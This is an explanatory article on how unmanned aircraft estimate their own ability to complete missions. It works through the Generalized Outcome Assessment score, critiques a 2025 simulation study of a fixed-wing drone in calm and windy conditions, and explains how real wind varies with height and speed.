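# Competency self-assessment for unmanned aircraft: from simulation to flight in variable weather

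## What is competency self-assessment, and why would an unmanned aircraft need it?

Competency self-assessment is a system's own estimate of how well it will do a given task under given conditions. In an unmanned aircraft, software computes the estimate and sends it to a supervisor, who assigns the mission and can change or stop it but does not fly the aircraft by hand. The supervisor uses the estimate to decide whether to launch, assign a less demanding mission, or wait for better weather.

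Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) built a simulated mission around that decision in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*. A team wants data from six sites and has 60 seconds to fly one small fixed-wing aircraft, with a mass of 2.6 kg and a wingspan of 2.6 m. The forecast is calm for one version of the mission and windy for the other, in which the researchers set the wind at a constant 7.07 metres per second (about 25 km/h). Before launch, the supervisor wants to know whether the aircraft will reach at least three sites, get to the first within 20 seconds, and have 40% of its battery left at the end. The supervisor can't tell from the forecast alone, and may have little experience to go on. For example, soldiers who operate the Raven, a small reconnaissance aircraft of the same general kind, train for only ten days.

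Overrating and underrating a robot both cause problems. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) point out in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that a supervisor who overrates a robot may push it beyond what it can do. An unexpected failure can then make the supervisor reluctant to use the robot later, even for tasks it can easily do.

### What it adds to existing safeguards

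Aircraft already monitor themselves in many ways, but most of this monitoring isn't designed to judge whether they can complete a particular mission. Fault detection identifies broken or degraded parts, but an aircraft with no faults may still lack the battery to visit three sites in the wind, while one with a weak motor may easily complete a short mission. A controller's tracking error is the current gap between the path it commands and the path the aircraft flies. This gap can stay small even when the battery is draining too fast for the aircraft to finish the mission.

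Competency self-assessment is most similar to the fixed wind limit in an operating manual. A limit is simple and easy to enforce, but at any given wind speed it either permits every mission or forbids every mission. In simulations by Conlon and colleagues, an aircraft flying in 7.07 m/s wind received the top confidence grade for reaching its first site within 20 seconds, but the bottom grade for finishing with 40% of its battery in the same wind.

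Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, define competence as a relation between four things: the agent (the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions), the context (which includes the hardware and the weather), the outcomes of interest, and a competency standard (the level of those outcomes that somebody outside the system demands). If the standard rises from three sites to four, the assessment changes even though the aircraft and the wind are the same.

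The same paper distinguishes self-assessment from two related fields. Explainable AI gives reasons for a system's individual actions and usually assumes that the system can do the task. Formal verification proves yes-or-no properties from a logical specification. Its guarantees are stronger than those of self-assessment, but the computation scales badly where chance plays a large part, as it does in wind.

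### How a learning aircraft decides, and what it can estimate

Most work on the subject describes decisions as Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. A state is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment. For the simulated aircraft, it has 18 entries: position, orientation, the rates at which both change, wind, battery level, air temperature and payload. An action is a command the software can give, here to the ailerons, elevator, rudder and thrust. A policy is a rule that picks an action in any state. A reward is a number that scores each step. The simulated aircraft gains reward for passing within 25 m of an unvisited site, and smaller terms discourage crashing and favour saving the battery.

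Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use repeated experience to find actions with a high total reward. In symbols, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the average total reward over the next $H$ steps:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The average depends on $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Nobody can write this function down exactly for a real aircraft in real air, so the designers train a world model to approximate it. In this case, the world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

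The aircraft then flies by model predictive control. At every time step, the planner generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, and ranks them by reward. The aircraft carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new observation, and the planner plans again.

The same software can also forecast the whole mission. A rollout is one simulated run from start to finish. Rollouts differ because the starting conditions vary and the planner samples its candidates at random, so a batch gives a spread of results: for example, three sites in most runs, two in some and none in a few. The supervisor sets an outcome threshold, the least acceptable result, and the software compares the spread with it. Conlon and colleagues use a score called Generalized Outcome Assessment, which weighs how far the rollouts exceed the threshold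 against how far they fall short.

Two kinds of uncertainty affect such a forecast. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as sensor noise or the timing of a gust, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more data would reduce it. A world model trained only in light winds has high epistemic uncertainty in a gale. The distinction matters to a supervisor because a model can predict a narrow spread of outcomes, and so report high confidence, only because its training left out the conditions that would widen the spread.

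The software makes a pre-flight assessment from the weather forecast, and makes or revises an in-flight assessment during the mission, when the wind may have changed. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, proposed using a fast statistical test to decide when to revise the assessment. The test compares what the robot observes with what its model predicted, and a poor match triggers a new assessment. The researchers tried this on a simulated delivery task. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop while it recalculates, as a ground robot can, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air.

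### From expert judgement to a DARPA programme

The idea took its present form in 2015, when Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes proposed that autonomous systems should report their "competency boundaries". Human experts would judge a system's capabilities and record by hand where each was likely to fail. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, criticize this approach because experts must assign a confidence value in advance to every scenario the system might meet. For a small aircraft, that would mean every combination of wind, payload, route and battery level.

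Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder set out to automate the judgement. Matthew Aitken's 2016 master's thesis simulated a system performing its task and computed a score from the balance between runs whose total reward was above a minimum acceptable level and runs whose total was below it. Brett Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis added a measure of the planning algorithm's quality and tested reports of both kinds on 255 online participants. The group calls its subject machine self-confidence. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines this as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals after accounting for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution.

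The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for estimating position and speed from noisy sensors, is an engineering precedent for competency self-assessment. It produces an error estimate along with every position estimate. Israelsen and Ahmed note that engineers can trust this error estimate when the filter is correctly tuned, because they have checked it against simulations and real sensor data. The two researchers want a similarly trustworthy confidence estimate for a whole task. Much remains to be done, because a mission can go wrong in many more ways than a position estimate, and there are far fewer repetitions against which to check the stated confidence.

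In January 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives weather and lighting as examples of changing conditions that make a machine's competence fluctuate, and states that autonomous systems could not report these fluctuations in real time. The announcement describes a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other does so with 99% accuracy, but has done it fewer than 100 times. The higher accuracy figure is based on less than a tenth of the experience, so the rider needs to see both accuracy and experience for each car.

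DARPA awarded four contracts that autumn, worth a total of 20.9 million dollars, to SRI International, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems. The plan was for three years of research and one of demonstrations, ending on military platforms, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. DARPA also asked the contractors for ways to validate the assessments. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the measures had to cover whether an assessment captures all the influences on competence, gets the effect of each one right and predicts the level of performance accurately, and whether the machine then maintains that level. DARPA's programme page, *CAML*, now lists the work as complete.

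Staff at the engineering company Draper, which was not one of those four contractors, worked with the Colorado group on the aircraft studies. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge partial DARPA funding for the 2025 paper. The collaboration had first applied self-assessment to a learning-based aircraft in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), with a simpler, single-target mission.

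By then there were enough competing methods to need sorting. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, divide them into three families:

- Test-based methods use statistical tests, and distances between probability distributions, to judge a system's performance.
- Learning-based methods train a model of competence from data, as Svegliato, Wray and colleagues do for robots and vehicles that learn from experience how much autonomy to exercise.
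- Knowledge-based methods reason from databases and ontologies (formal descriptions of a subject area) that experts have written.

### The five factors of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

The Colorado framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, belongs mainly to the test-based family, though it borrows from the other two. It splits the question "can the system do this?" into five, each tied to a different part of the decision process:

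- Alignment with user intent: has the software translated what the supervisor wants into the right goals?
- Model and data validity: do the system's models match the real world well enough?
- Solver quality: is the planning algorithm good enough for this task, given the approximations it makes?
- Expected outcome assessment: do the possible results of the plan meet the supervisor's standard?
- Historical performance and experience: what do past attempts at this task, or similar ones, suggest?

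A more direct alternative is to list the assumptions behind a design and check during operation that each still holds. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that this can work alone, because a complex system has an enormous number of assumptions, designers cannot tell in advance which will matter, and a broken assumption may only shift the odds of success. Their framework instead evaluates the consequences of all the assumptions together by simulating the task and comparing the results with the standard. This is more practical, but the simulated results will not reveal an assumption that is wrong in the simulator itself.

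By 2024 the group had worked out two of the five factors in detail, outcome assessment and solver quality. Solver quality compares the onboard planner with a slower "trusted" planner that has more computing time. The trusted planner is too slow to run on every new task, so the researchers train a statistical model to predict the rewards it would have earned. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the two planners are about equally good. In tests on a simulated delivery truck that had to evade pursuers, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead performed about equally well on a road network with 13 junctions. On a network with 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 steps ahead. A planner that is adequate for one mission may therefore perform poorly on a larger one.

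Researchers had partly developed ways to assess model validity. They had used a surprise index, which measures how improbable an observation is under the system's model, to trigger new outcome assessments on mobile robots. Israelsen and colleagues offer suggestions for user intent and past experience but say that further work is needed.

The factors also depend on one another in one direction, since the outcome score depends on the planner and both depend on the model. In one simulated delivery, the planner had not finished computing its policy, and every run ended with a negative reward. The outcome score was −1, the lowest possible, which was a correct forecast. But a supervisor who saw only that score could easily have blamed the road network instead of the unfinished policy. On a windy day, a supervisor could similarly ground an aircraft because of the weather when its planner needed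 a few more seconds of computing.

The opposite error, a model that understates the wind's effect on the aircraft, is more dangerous because its rollouts and outcome score will look good. A check on model validity is supposed to catch this, but the strict statistical version needs records of real missions, which a system does not have before its first flight in new conditions. Conlon and colleagues computed only the outcome factor for their aircraft, in a simulator with constant wind.

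## How does an aircraft assess itself in simulation, and what have the tests shown?

Conlon and colleagues graded their simulated aircraft with Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA), which reduces the results of a batch of rollouts to one number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the rollouts beat the supervisor's threshold by more, in total, than they fell short of it. A supervisor can easily misread this number as the probability of success.

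### Where the score comes from

GOA is a revision of outcome assessment, the score from Aitken's 2016 thesis, which compares the total reward $R$ of each simulated run with a minimum acceptable total, $R^*$. The software works out two averages. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed $R^*$, counting every run below $R^*$ as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting every run above $R^*$ as zero:

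$$\mathrm{UPM}=\int_{R^*}^{\infty}(R-R^*)\,p(R)\,dR,\qquad \mathrm{LPM}=\int_{-\infty}^{R^*}(R^*-R)\,p(R)\,dR$$

The ratio UPM/LPM comes from finance, where analysts use it to judge whether an investment is likely to stay above a target return. It can take any value from zero to infinity, which would be awkward to report, so Aitken passed it through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between −1 and 1:

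$$\mathrm{OA}=\frac{2}{1+(\mathrm{UPM}/\mathrm{LPM})^{-1}}-1=\frac{\mathrm{UPM}-\mathrm{LPM}}{\mathrm{UPM}+\mathrm{LPM}}$$

Israelsen and colleagues reject the simplest report, the average reward that a planner already tries to maximise, because an average hides the spread of results. In 10,000 simulated runs of their delivery truck, the total rewards formed two clusters, one for successful deliveries and a slightly larger one for runs in which the pursuers caught the truck. The average of two such clusters is a middling result that few runs produce. People also tend to judge a result as a gain or loss from some reference point, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in their cumulative prospect theory. The ratio similarly separates gains from losses, without the need to fit a psychological model to each supervisor.

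In its general form, the ratio raises every margin to a power $\alpha$ before averaging. With $\alpha=0$, the size of the margins has no effect and the ratio becomes the odds of success. With $\alpha=2$, large margins dominate, and the result is hard to explain to anyone without statistical training. Israelsen and colleagues chose $\alpha=1$ because the odds alone don't show how far a system is likely to exceed or miss its target. In their example, a task is equally likely to end with a score of 25 or −5, and the threshold is 0. The odds of success are even, but with $\alpha=1$ the ratio is 5 and the final score is 2/3, because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

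Total reward is a poor unit for a supervisor to set thresholds in, though. The simulated aircraft earns 10 points for each site it visits and 0.004 points for each second its battery level is at or above zero. The battery reward adds up to at most 0.24 points over a 60-second mission, about a fortieth of the reward for one site. A supervisor who required a total of 30 points would in effect be asking for three sites, and would learn almost nothing about the battery. Designers also adjust rewards to improve the aircraft's behaviour, and each adjustment changes what a threshold in reward points means.

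Conlon and colleagues also had difficulty applying the older method to a learning aircraft, because the method assumed known probabilities for each next state, a fixed policy and a stable reward function. Their aircraft has no fixed policy, because its planner draws new candidate actions at random every second. They therefore simulated the aircraft and its planner together and scored the outcomes.

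In a 2022 precursor to the 2025 experiment, Conlon and colleagues computed both scores for two outcomes, whether the aircraft could hold a given altitude and whether it could keep its sensor over the target zone. They call GOA the more intuitive score, and the 2025 experiment uses only GOA.

### Computing GOA step by step

1. The software runs the mission $N$ times from start to finish.
2. It extracts one outcome from every run, such as the number of sites visited.
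3. It sorts the possible values into classes and numbers them from worst to best. The number of sites can serve as its own rank. For the time to the first site the order reverses, so that 60 seconds gets the lowest rank and 0 seconds the highest.
4. The supervisor sets the outcome threshold, $z^*$, which is the lowest acceptable rank.
5. The software adds up the margins on each side of the threshold, weighting each rank $z$ by $P(z)$, the share of runs that ended there.
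6. It combines the two sums into a score, and attaches a verbal label.

In symbols:

$$U=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)\,P(z),\qquad L=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z),\qquad \mathrm{GOA}=\frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

The "+1" in $U$ gives some weight to a run that lands exactly on the threshold. Without it, an aircraft that visited exactly three sites in every run would have $U=0$ and $L=0$ for a threshold of three, and the score would not exist. (The 2025 paper prints the lower sum with $z\le z^*$, where Israelsen and colleagues have $z<z^*$. The extra term equals zero, so the two versions agree.)

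Suppose that, of 25 rollouts in a strong wind, one visits no sites, three visit one, eight visit two, nine visit three and four visit four. The average is 2.48 sites and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 1.02. Both are close to the figures the researchers report for their windy condition.

For a threshold of three sites, the nine runs that visit three sites each add 1 to the upper sum and the four that visit four each add 2, for a total of 17. The eight runs that visit two sites each add 1 to the lower sum, the three that visit one each add 2, and the run that visits none adds 3, which also totals 17. Dividing both sums by the 25 runs gives $U=L=0.68$, so GOA is 0.

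| Threshold | $U$ | $L$ | GOA | Runs that meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 sites | 1.52 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| At least 3 sites | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| At least 4 sites | 0.16 | 1.52 | −0.81 | 4 of 25 (16%) |

### Why GOA is not a probability

GOA depends on the size of each margin as well as the success rate. Its scores are therefore more extreme at both ends than the 0.68, 0.04 and −0.68 that would result from rescaling success rates of 84%, 52% and 16% to run from −1 to 1.

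The difference is modest here, but it can be large. For example, two batches of 20 rollouts with a threshold of three sites can both have a GOA of 0. In the first, 15 runs visit exactly three sites and five visit none, so the margins total 15 × 1 above the threshold and 5 × 3 below it. In the second, four runs visit all six sites and 16 visit two, so the margins total 4 × 4 above and 16 × 1 below. The supervisor sees the same score whether the mission succeeds 75% of the time, as in the first batch, or 20%, as in the second.

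Israelsen and colleagues note that a moderately positive score could mean likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or likely small losses with a remote chance of a large gain. They suggest giving more weight to large margins, using separate thresholds for gains and losses, or computing the score for a range of thresholds.

Whether weighting by margin helps depends on the outcome being scored. If a supervisor would like three sites visited but can make use of two, a run that visits two is better than one that visits none, and a score that treats those runs alike loses that information. If the aircraft needs 40% of its battery to get home, having 90% left in one run does not make up for falling short in another. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the odds version where only success or failure matters.

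The choice of classes affects the score too. With only two classes, "below the threshold" and "at or above it", every margin equals 1 and GOA becomes twice the success rate minus one. For a threshold of four sites, the same 25 rollouts then score −0.68, compared with −0.81 when there were seven classes. GOA also assumes that neighbouring ranks are equally far apart, so going from no sites to one counts as much as going from three to four, even if the first site provides most of the useful data.

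The labels add a further layer of interpretation. Conlon and colleagues take them from Israelsen's 2019 thesis:

| Label | GOA | What the label is meant to convey |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | above 0.5 | high certainty of success |
| Good | 0.2 to 0.5 | a high but not certain chance of success |
| Fair | −0.2 to 0.2 | an even chance |
| Bad | −0.5 to −0.1 | a high but not certain chance of failure |
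| Very bad | −1 to −0.5 | high certainty of failure |

The ranges for "fair" and "bad" overlap, so a score of −0.15 fits both. The results section of the paper gives no range for "fair", so the one in the table comes from the discussion, where the researchers apply the label to an example. The overlap is easy to fix, but the wording of the labels is a bigger problem. "Fair" is supposed to indicate an even chance, yet both batches of 20 rollouts above would get that label, with success rates of 75% and 20%. "Very good" starts where $U$ is three times $L$, which for a pass-or-fail outcome corresponds to a success rate of 75%. A mission that fails almost one time in four would therefore get a label that stands for high certainty.

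### The simulated aircraft

The 2025 experiment simulated an aircraft called the Techpod in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator. At each step the software applied one command, let the simulation run for one second, paused it and returned the new state. A command could move the ailerons, elevator and rudder by up to 20 degrees either way and set the thrust between zero and maximum. This control was unusually coarse, since autopilots on real aircraft normally adjust the control surfaces many times a second.

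The battery model was a single line of arithmetic:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-\tfrac{10}{6}\,T_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $b$ is the battery level in percent, $T$ is thrust as a fraction of the maximum, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step in seconds. At full thrust the battery empties in 60 seconds. The researchers chose the constant to drain the battery this quickly; the Raven, the aircraft they had in mind, can fly for more than an hour. The model leaves out the energy used to move the control surfaces and the effects of cold and battery age.

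To train the world model, the researchers flew 40,000 one-minute flights in Gazebo (about 667 hours) with random commands, recording the state once a second. They used the data to train a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. The network predicts changes in the aircraft's position and attitude, and the software adds these up to get the new position. The researchers expressed the changes in a frame of reference that turns with the aircraft's heading but keeps gravity pointing the same way. A manoeuvre therefore produces the same numbers wherever the aircraft is and whichever way it is heading, so the network can learn the manoeuvre more easily.

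During training, the network had to predict ten steps ahead from any given state. The researchers adjusted it to reduce the total error over those ten steps:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{s}_{t,i}-s_{t,i}\right|$$

In this formula $\hat{s}$ is the predicted state, $s$ is the true state and $n$ is the number of examples in a training batch. The formula raises doubt about whether the world model is "probabilistic", as the researchers call it throughout. They state early in the paper that they trained the network by maximum likelihood, which can teach a network to predict a spread of possible next states. But the loss they later give is a mean absolute error, which rewards a single best guess. Training on that loss alone would not teach a network to widen its forecast where its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to limited knowledge, is higher.

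As the planner samples sequences of actions, it shifts its search towards those with the highest predicted reward. After each predicted move, the software looks up the wind at the new position in a wind map. The planner therefore never has to estimate the wind from its effect on the aircraft, an advantage no real aircraft has.

Each mission began 150 m above the ground, about 220 m from the nearest site. The six sites lay in two groups of three, one on each side of the aircraft's starting line. The paper lists the same coordinates for the second and third sites, probably a misprint, since that would leave one group with only two distinct locations. The starting position was fixed, but the software chose the attitude at random, along with a forward speed between 0 and 30 m/s. The paper lets the roll angle vary over a full circle, which would start some missions with the aircraft upside down,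 so the researchers may have meant the heading.

### What the assessments showed

The researchers flew 25 rollouts in still air and 25 in the 7.07 m/s wind and scored each batch on three outcomes. The averages below have standard deviations in brackets.

| Outcome | Calm | Windy | Threshold | Grade when calm | Grade in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) | at least 40% | very good | very bad |
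| Time to first site | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) | within 20 s | very good | very good |
| Sites visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | at least 3 | very good | fair |
| Sites visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | at least 4 | very bad | very bad |

The results for sites visited show most clearly what GOA adds to an average. The averages are close, at 3 in still air and 2.5 in the wind, but nearly every run in still air visited exactly three sites, while the number in the wind ranged from none to four. The layout of the sites probably explains the consistency in still air, because the aircraft turned left or right at the start, collected the three sites on that side and ran out of time. As the threshold rises from three sites to four, GOA drops from 1 to −1 in still air, whereas in the wind it falls gradually. A supervisor who needed four sites would get a slightly better score on the windy day, because a few windy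 runs visited four and no calm run did, though both scores are labelled "very bad".

The battery labels are much stronger than the evidence for them. Final battery levels varied widely in both batches, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in each. If they followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, about 70% of calm missions, labeled "very good", would finish with at least 40% of the battery, and GOA would be about 0.59. In the wind, where the label was "very bad", about 29% of missions would still meet the threshold, and GOA would be about −0.59. A bell curve is only a rough fit, because a battery can't go below zero, but it also reproduces the grades that the researchers report for thresholds of 10% and 70%. A supervisor who reads "very good" and launches in still air should therefore expect to miss the battery target roughly three times in ten.

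Wind did not change the standard deviation of the battery results, so most of the variation probably came from the random starting conditions and the planner's random search. A supervisor at the launch site would know something about the starting speed and attitude, so a forecast for that launch could be much narrower. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022), a related study of forecasting with learned world models, defines competency as a belief about performance "under given starting conditions". The 25 rollouts instead average over a wide range of starts, so they describe a type of mission more than a specific flight.

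The planner also had very little incentive to save the battery. As printed, the reward for the battery is the same at 5% charge as at 95%. Israelsen and colleagues say that any outcome score should rise when a planner gets better at earning its reward. The battery score may not meet this condition, because a better planner would visit more sites, might use more thrust to do so, and could then get a lower battery grade. The grade is still useful to a supervisor who cares about the battery, but it partly measures the mismatch between the supervisor's goals and the reward the designers chose. Crashing also has little effect on the reward. The penalty for being at or below ground level is 0.01 points per step, a thousandth of the reward for one site, and none of the three outcomes records whether the aircraft crashed.

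The figures for the time to the first site are not quite consistent. Conlon and colleagues report a GOA of 1.0 in both winds for any limit above 20 seconds, which would require every run to arrive in time. They also write that some windy runs may not reach a site until the last few seconds of the mission. If one run out of 25 arrived after 55 seconds and the average was still 16 seconds, GOA for a 20-second limit would be about 0.64, which would still count as "very good" but is well below 1.0.

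The researchers also don't explain how they timed a run that visited no sites, which they describe as possible in the wind. Counting even one such run among the 25 rollouts as 60 seconds would push the standard deviation above the reported 8 seconds, so they may have left these runs out. If so, the score measures only how quickly the aircraft arrives when it does arrive. A supervisor would want a complete failure to lower the timing grade, but it would have no effect if those runs were excluded.

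### What the experiment did not test

The researchers conclude that GOA can capture changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve its mission. They concede that better performance in calm air was "expected and obvious", and say their contribution is turning that difference into scores. But GOA is a fixed formula applied to a histogram. If outcomes get worse across the board, $U$ can't rise and $L$ can't fall, so the score can't go up. The experiment shows that the whole process works for an aircraft with a learned world model and a planner that replans every second, which the earlier method could not handle, but it does not show that the histograms were right.

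Whether they could have been wrong depends on where the rollouts came from, and the paper is unclear about this. According to the caption of its method diagram, the rollouts come from the learned world model, which fits the group's earlier work. In 2023, Conlon and colleagues described GOA as rolling out the predictions of a world model, which could be a neural network, and the abstract of the 2022 precursor refers to trajectories that capture uncertainty from both the planner and the model. But Gazebo is the more likely source, because the researchers twice state in the text of the 2025 paper that it produced the rollouts. They also attribute most of the 46.7 seconds of computing time to simulating trajectories, and link that time to the simulator's dynamics engine.

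If Gazebo did produce the 25 forecast runs, the learned model influenced what the aircraft did, but not how the software predicted the result. Gazebo would then have simulated both the forecast and the mission itself, so the only error in the forecast would be sampling error from using 25 runs. A forecast for a real flight would also have errors in the aerodynamics and wind, because a simulator always differs from the air the aircraft flies through.

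If the learned model produced the rollouts, the forecasts could have been badly wrong. The researchers trained the network to predict ten seconds ahead, but a mission lasts 60. Small errors in each prediction feed into the next and can grow. The training flights also used random commands, so they may have included little of the steady, purposeful flying the planner is meant to produce. Running the same missions in Gazebo would have exposed these errors, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

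A proper check needs a second set of missions that were not used to make the forecast. The researchers could have computed a success rate from one batch of 25 rollouts, then compared it with the success rate of a few hundred new missions flown under the same conditions. Repeating this over many winds, routes and starting speeds would show whether missions with a forecast success rate of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. The comparison has to use success rates because a GOA of 0.77 does not measure how often an outcome will occur.

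Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, trained a second model to correct a robot's assessment of itself, and tested it on a simulated navigation task and on a manipulation task with a Sawyer robot arm. They measured calibration, the average gap between stated confidence and the observed success rate, and discriminability, which is roughly the chance that a successful attempt received a higher confidence score than a failed one. Both measures are necessary because a forecaster that always gave the overall success rate would be well calibrated but useless for choosing between missions. The second model calibrated the original assessment as well as standard statistical corrections did, and it distinguished successes from failures very well even where the original assessment did not.

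Israelsen and colleagues report that two earlier studies used the odds version of the score to show that long-range forecasts of success and failure were calibrated for learning agents with deep neural networks in noisy simulated tasks. There is no equivalent result for the aircraft in the 2025 experiment in either wind.

In both experiments, the wind was constant for the whole minute and the same everywhere in the mission area, although the researchers promise varying weather in the paper's introduction, with a stochastic wind model in which the wind changes at random. They don't report which winds the 40,000 training flights included, so it is unclear whether the windy condition was new to the world model.

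The tests used only one wind direction, and it may have helped the aircraft. The reported wind was 5 m/s along each of the two horizontal axes. If these figures describe the direction in which the air moves, as is usual for a velocity, the wind blew from the starting point towards the sites. It was within 20 degrees of a pure tailwind on the way to the nearest site on one side, and it still came from behind on the direct route to the other two sites in that group. This would explain why the average time to the first site was slightly shorter in the "adverse" wind than in still air.

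A tailwind would also make the poor battery results harder to blame on the wind alone. It should help an aircraft reach the three sites with less energy, yet the windy flights wandered and used about 50% more battery than the calm ones. The planner or its world model may have handled the wind badly. Without a solver-quality score, GOA can't distinguish a hard mission from a poor planner.

The same wind from the opposite direction could have changed the grades. In still air, the aircraft flew about 200 m to its first site at an average of about 12 m/s. At the same airspeed, a headwind of nearly 7 m/s would cut its ground speed to a little over 5 m/s, and the trip would take almost 40 seconds. The aircraft would then fail the mission to reach a site within 20 seconds, which was graded "very good" in a wind of 7.07 m/s. A supervisor could not foresee this from a report that gives only the wind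 speed.

Conlon and colleagues say they chose a short mission and few conditions to limit the complexity of training the model while still demonstrating GOA on a realistic type of mission. They call the work an important first step. Starting this way was reasonable because a model of changing wind needs more varied training data, and a failure would have been harder to trace in a more complicated test. Their simulator could already have modeled changing wind, because the software that supplied the wind generated a new value at every step, but in these experiments every value was the same.

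## How does real wind differ from the wind in a simulator?

Real wind changes with height, from place to place and from one second to the next. In the simulator that Conlon and colleagues used, the wind was the same everywhere and never changed. Many studies of small aircraft make a similar simplification. *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations* (Cole and Wickenheiser, 2019) lists several that treat wind as a constant push and others in which it rises and falls in a sine wave. How much the simplification matters depends largely on how fast the aircraft flies.

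### Why wind affects a slow aircraft more

An aircraft's velocity over the ground is the sum of its velocity through the air and the velocity of the wind:

$$\vec{V}_{\text{ground}}=\vec{V}_{\text{air}}+\vec{V}_{\text{wind}}$$

The three velocities, drawn as arrows, form the "wind triangle". An aircraft with airspeed $V$ flying straight into a wind of speed $W$ has a ground speed of $V-W$. To fly straight across the wind, it has to point its nose partly into the wind, which reduces its ground speed to $\sqrt{V^2-W^2}$. The table compares two aircraft in a 7 m/s wind, one flying at 15 m/s and the other at 60 m/s, roughly the speed of a light piloted aeroplane.

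| In a 7 m/s wind | 15 m/s aircraft | 60 m/s aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ground speed into the wind | 8 m/s | 53 m/s |
| Ground speed with the wind behind | 22 m/s | 67 m/s |
| Ground speed across the wind | 13.3 m/s | 59.6 m/s |
| Angle between nose and path, across the wind | 28° | 7° |
| Extra time to fly upwind and back | 28% | 1.4% |

The tailwind on the way back doesn't make up for the headwind on the way out, because the aircraft spends longer in the headwind. The round trip takes $1/(1-(W/V)^2)$ times as long as in still air, and this factor grows without limit as the wind speed $W$ approaches the airspeed $V$. Schopferer's route-planning method for fixed-wing aircraft, from *Extensions to the Dubins Airplane Method*, therefore only works if the airspeed exceeds the wind speed by a safe margin. Schopferer writes that engineers long treated wind as a disturbance for the autopilot to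 correct, and began to plan for it when small, slow drones became common.

Wind also affects turns. In still air, an aircraft flying at 15 m/s and banked at 30 degrees completes a circle about 80 m wide in 17 seconds. In a 7 m/s wind, it drifts 116 m downwind during that turn.

Gusts also upset a slow aircraft more, because of how lift depends on airspeed:

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,V^2\,S\,C_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the air density, $S$ is the wing area, and $C_L$ is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and the angle at which it meets the air. A sudden headwind gust of 1 m/s raises the lift of the 15 m/s aircraft by 14% and the lift of the 60 m/s aircraft by 3%. Lightness matters mainly because a lighter aircraft with the same wing needs less lift, so it can fly more slowly.

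### Wind that varies with height

The simplest improvement on a constant wind is a mean wind that increases with height, because friction with the ground slows the lowest air. Engineers commonly use a logarithmic profile:

$$u(h)=u_{20}\,\frac{\ln(h/z_0)}{\ln(20/z_0)}$$

The height $h$ is in feet, $u_{20}$ is the wind speed at 20 feet (6 m), and $z_0$ is a roughness length. According to Exponenta's *Calculate wind shear conditions*, the US military version of the formula sets $z_0$ at 0.15 feet for take-off, approach and landing, and at 2 feet for all other flight. These conventional values depend on the phase of flight rather than the ground below, so they can't replace local measurements.

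If the wind at 6 m is 7 m/s, the formula gives 11.6 m/s at 150 m with the smaller roughness length and 16.7 m/s with the larger one. An aircraft with an airspeed of 15 m/s would drift backwards when flying into the stronger wind. A supervisor who measures 7 m/s with a handheld instrument could therefore badly misjudge a mission at 150 m.

The same calculation in reverse gives a wind of only 3 to 4 m/s near the ground in the 2025 experiment, if its 7.07 m/s wind is the wind at 150 m. Using the same wind at every height was still a reasonable approximation within that mission, because the sites were between 100 and 150 m up and wind speed changes by only 5 to 8% over that range.

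### Adding turbulence

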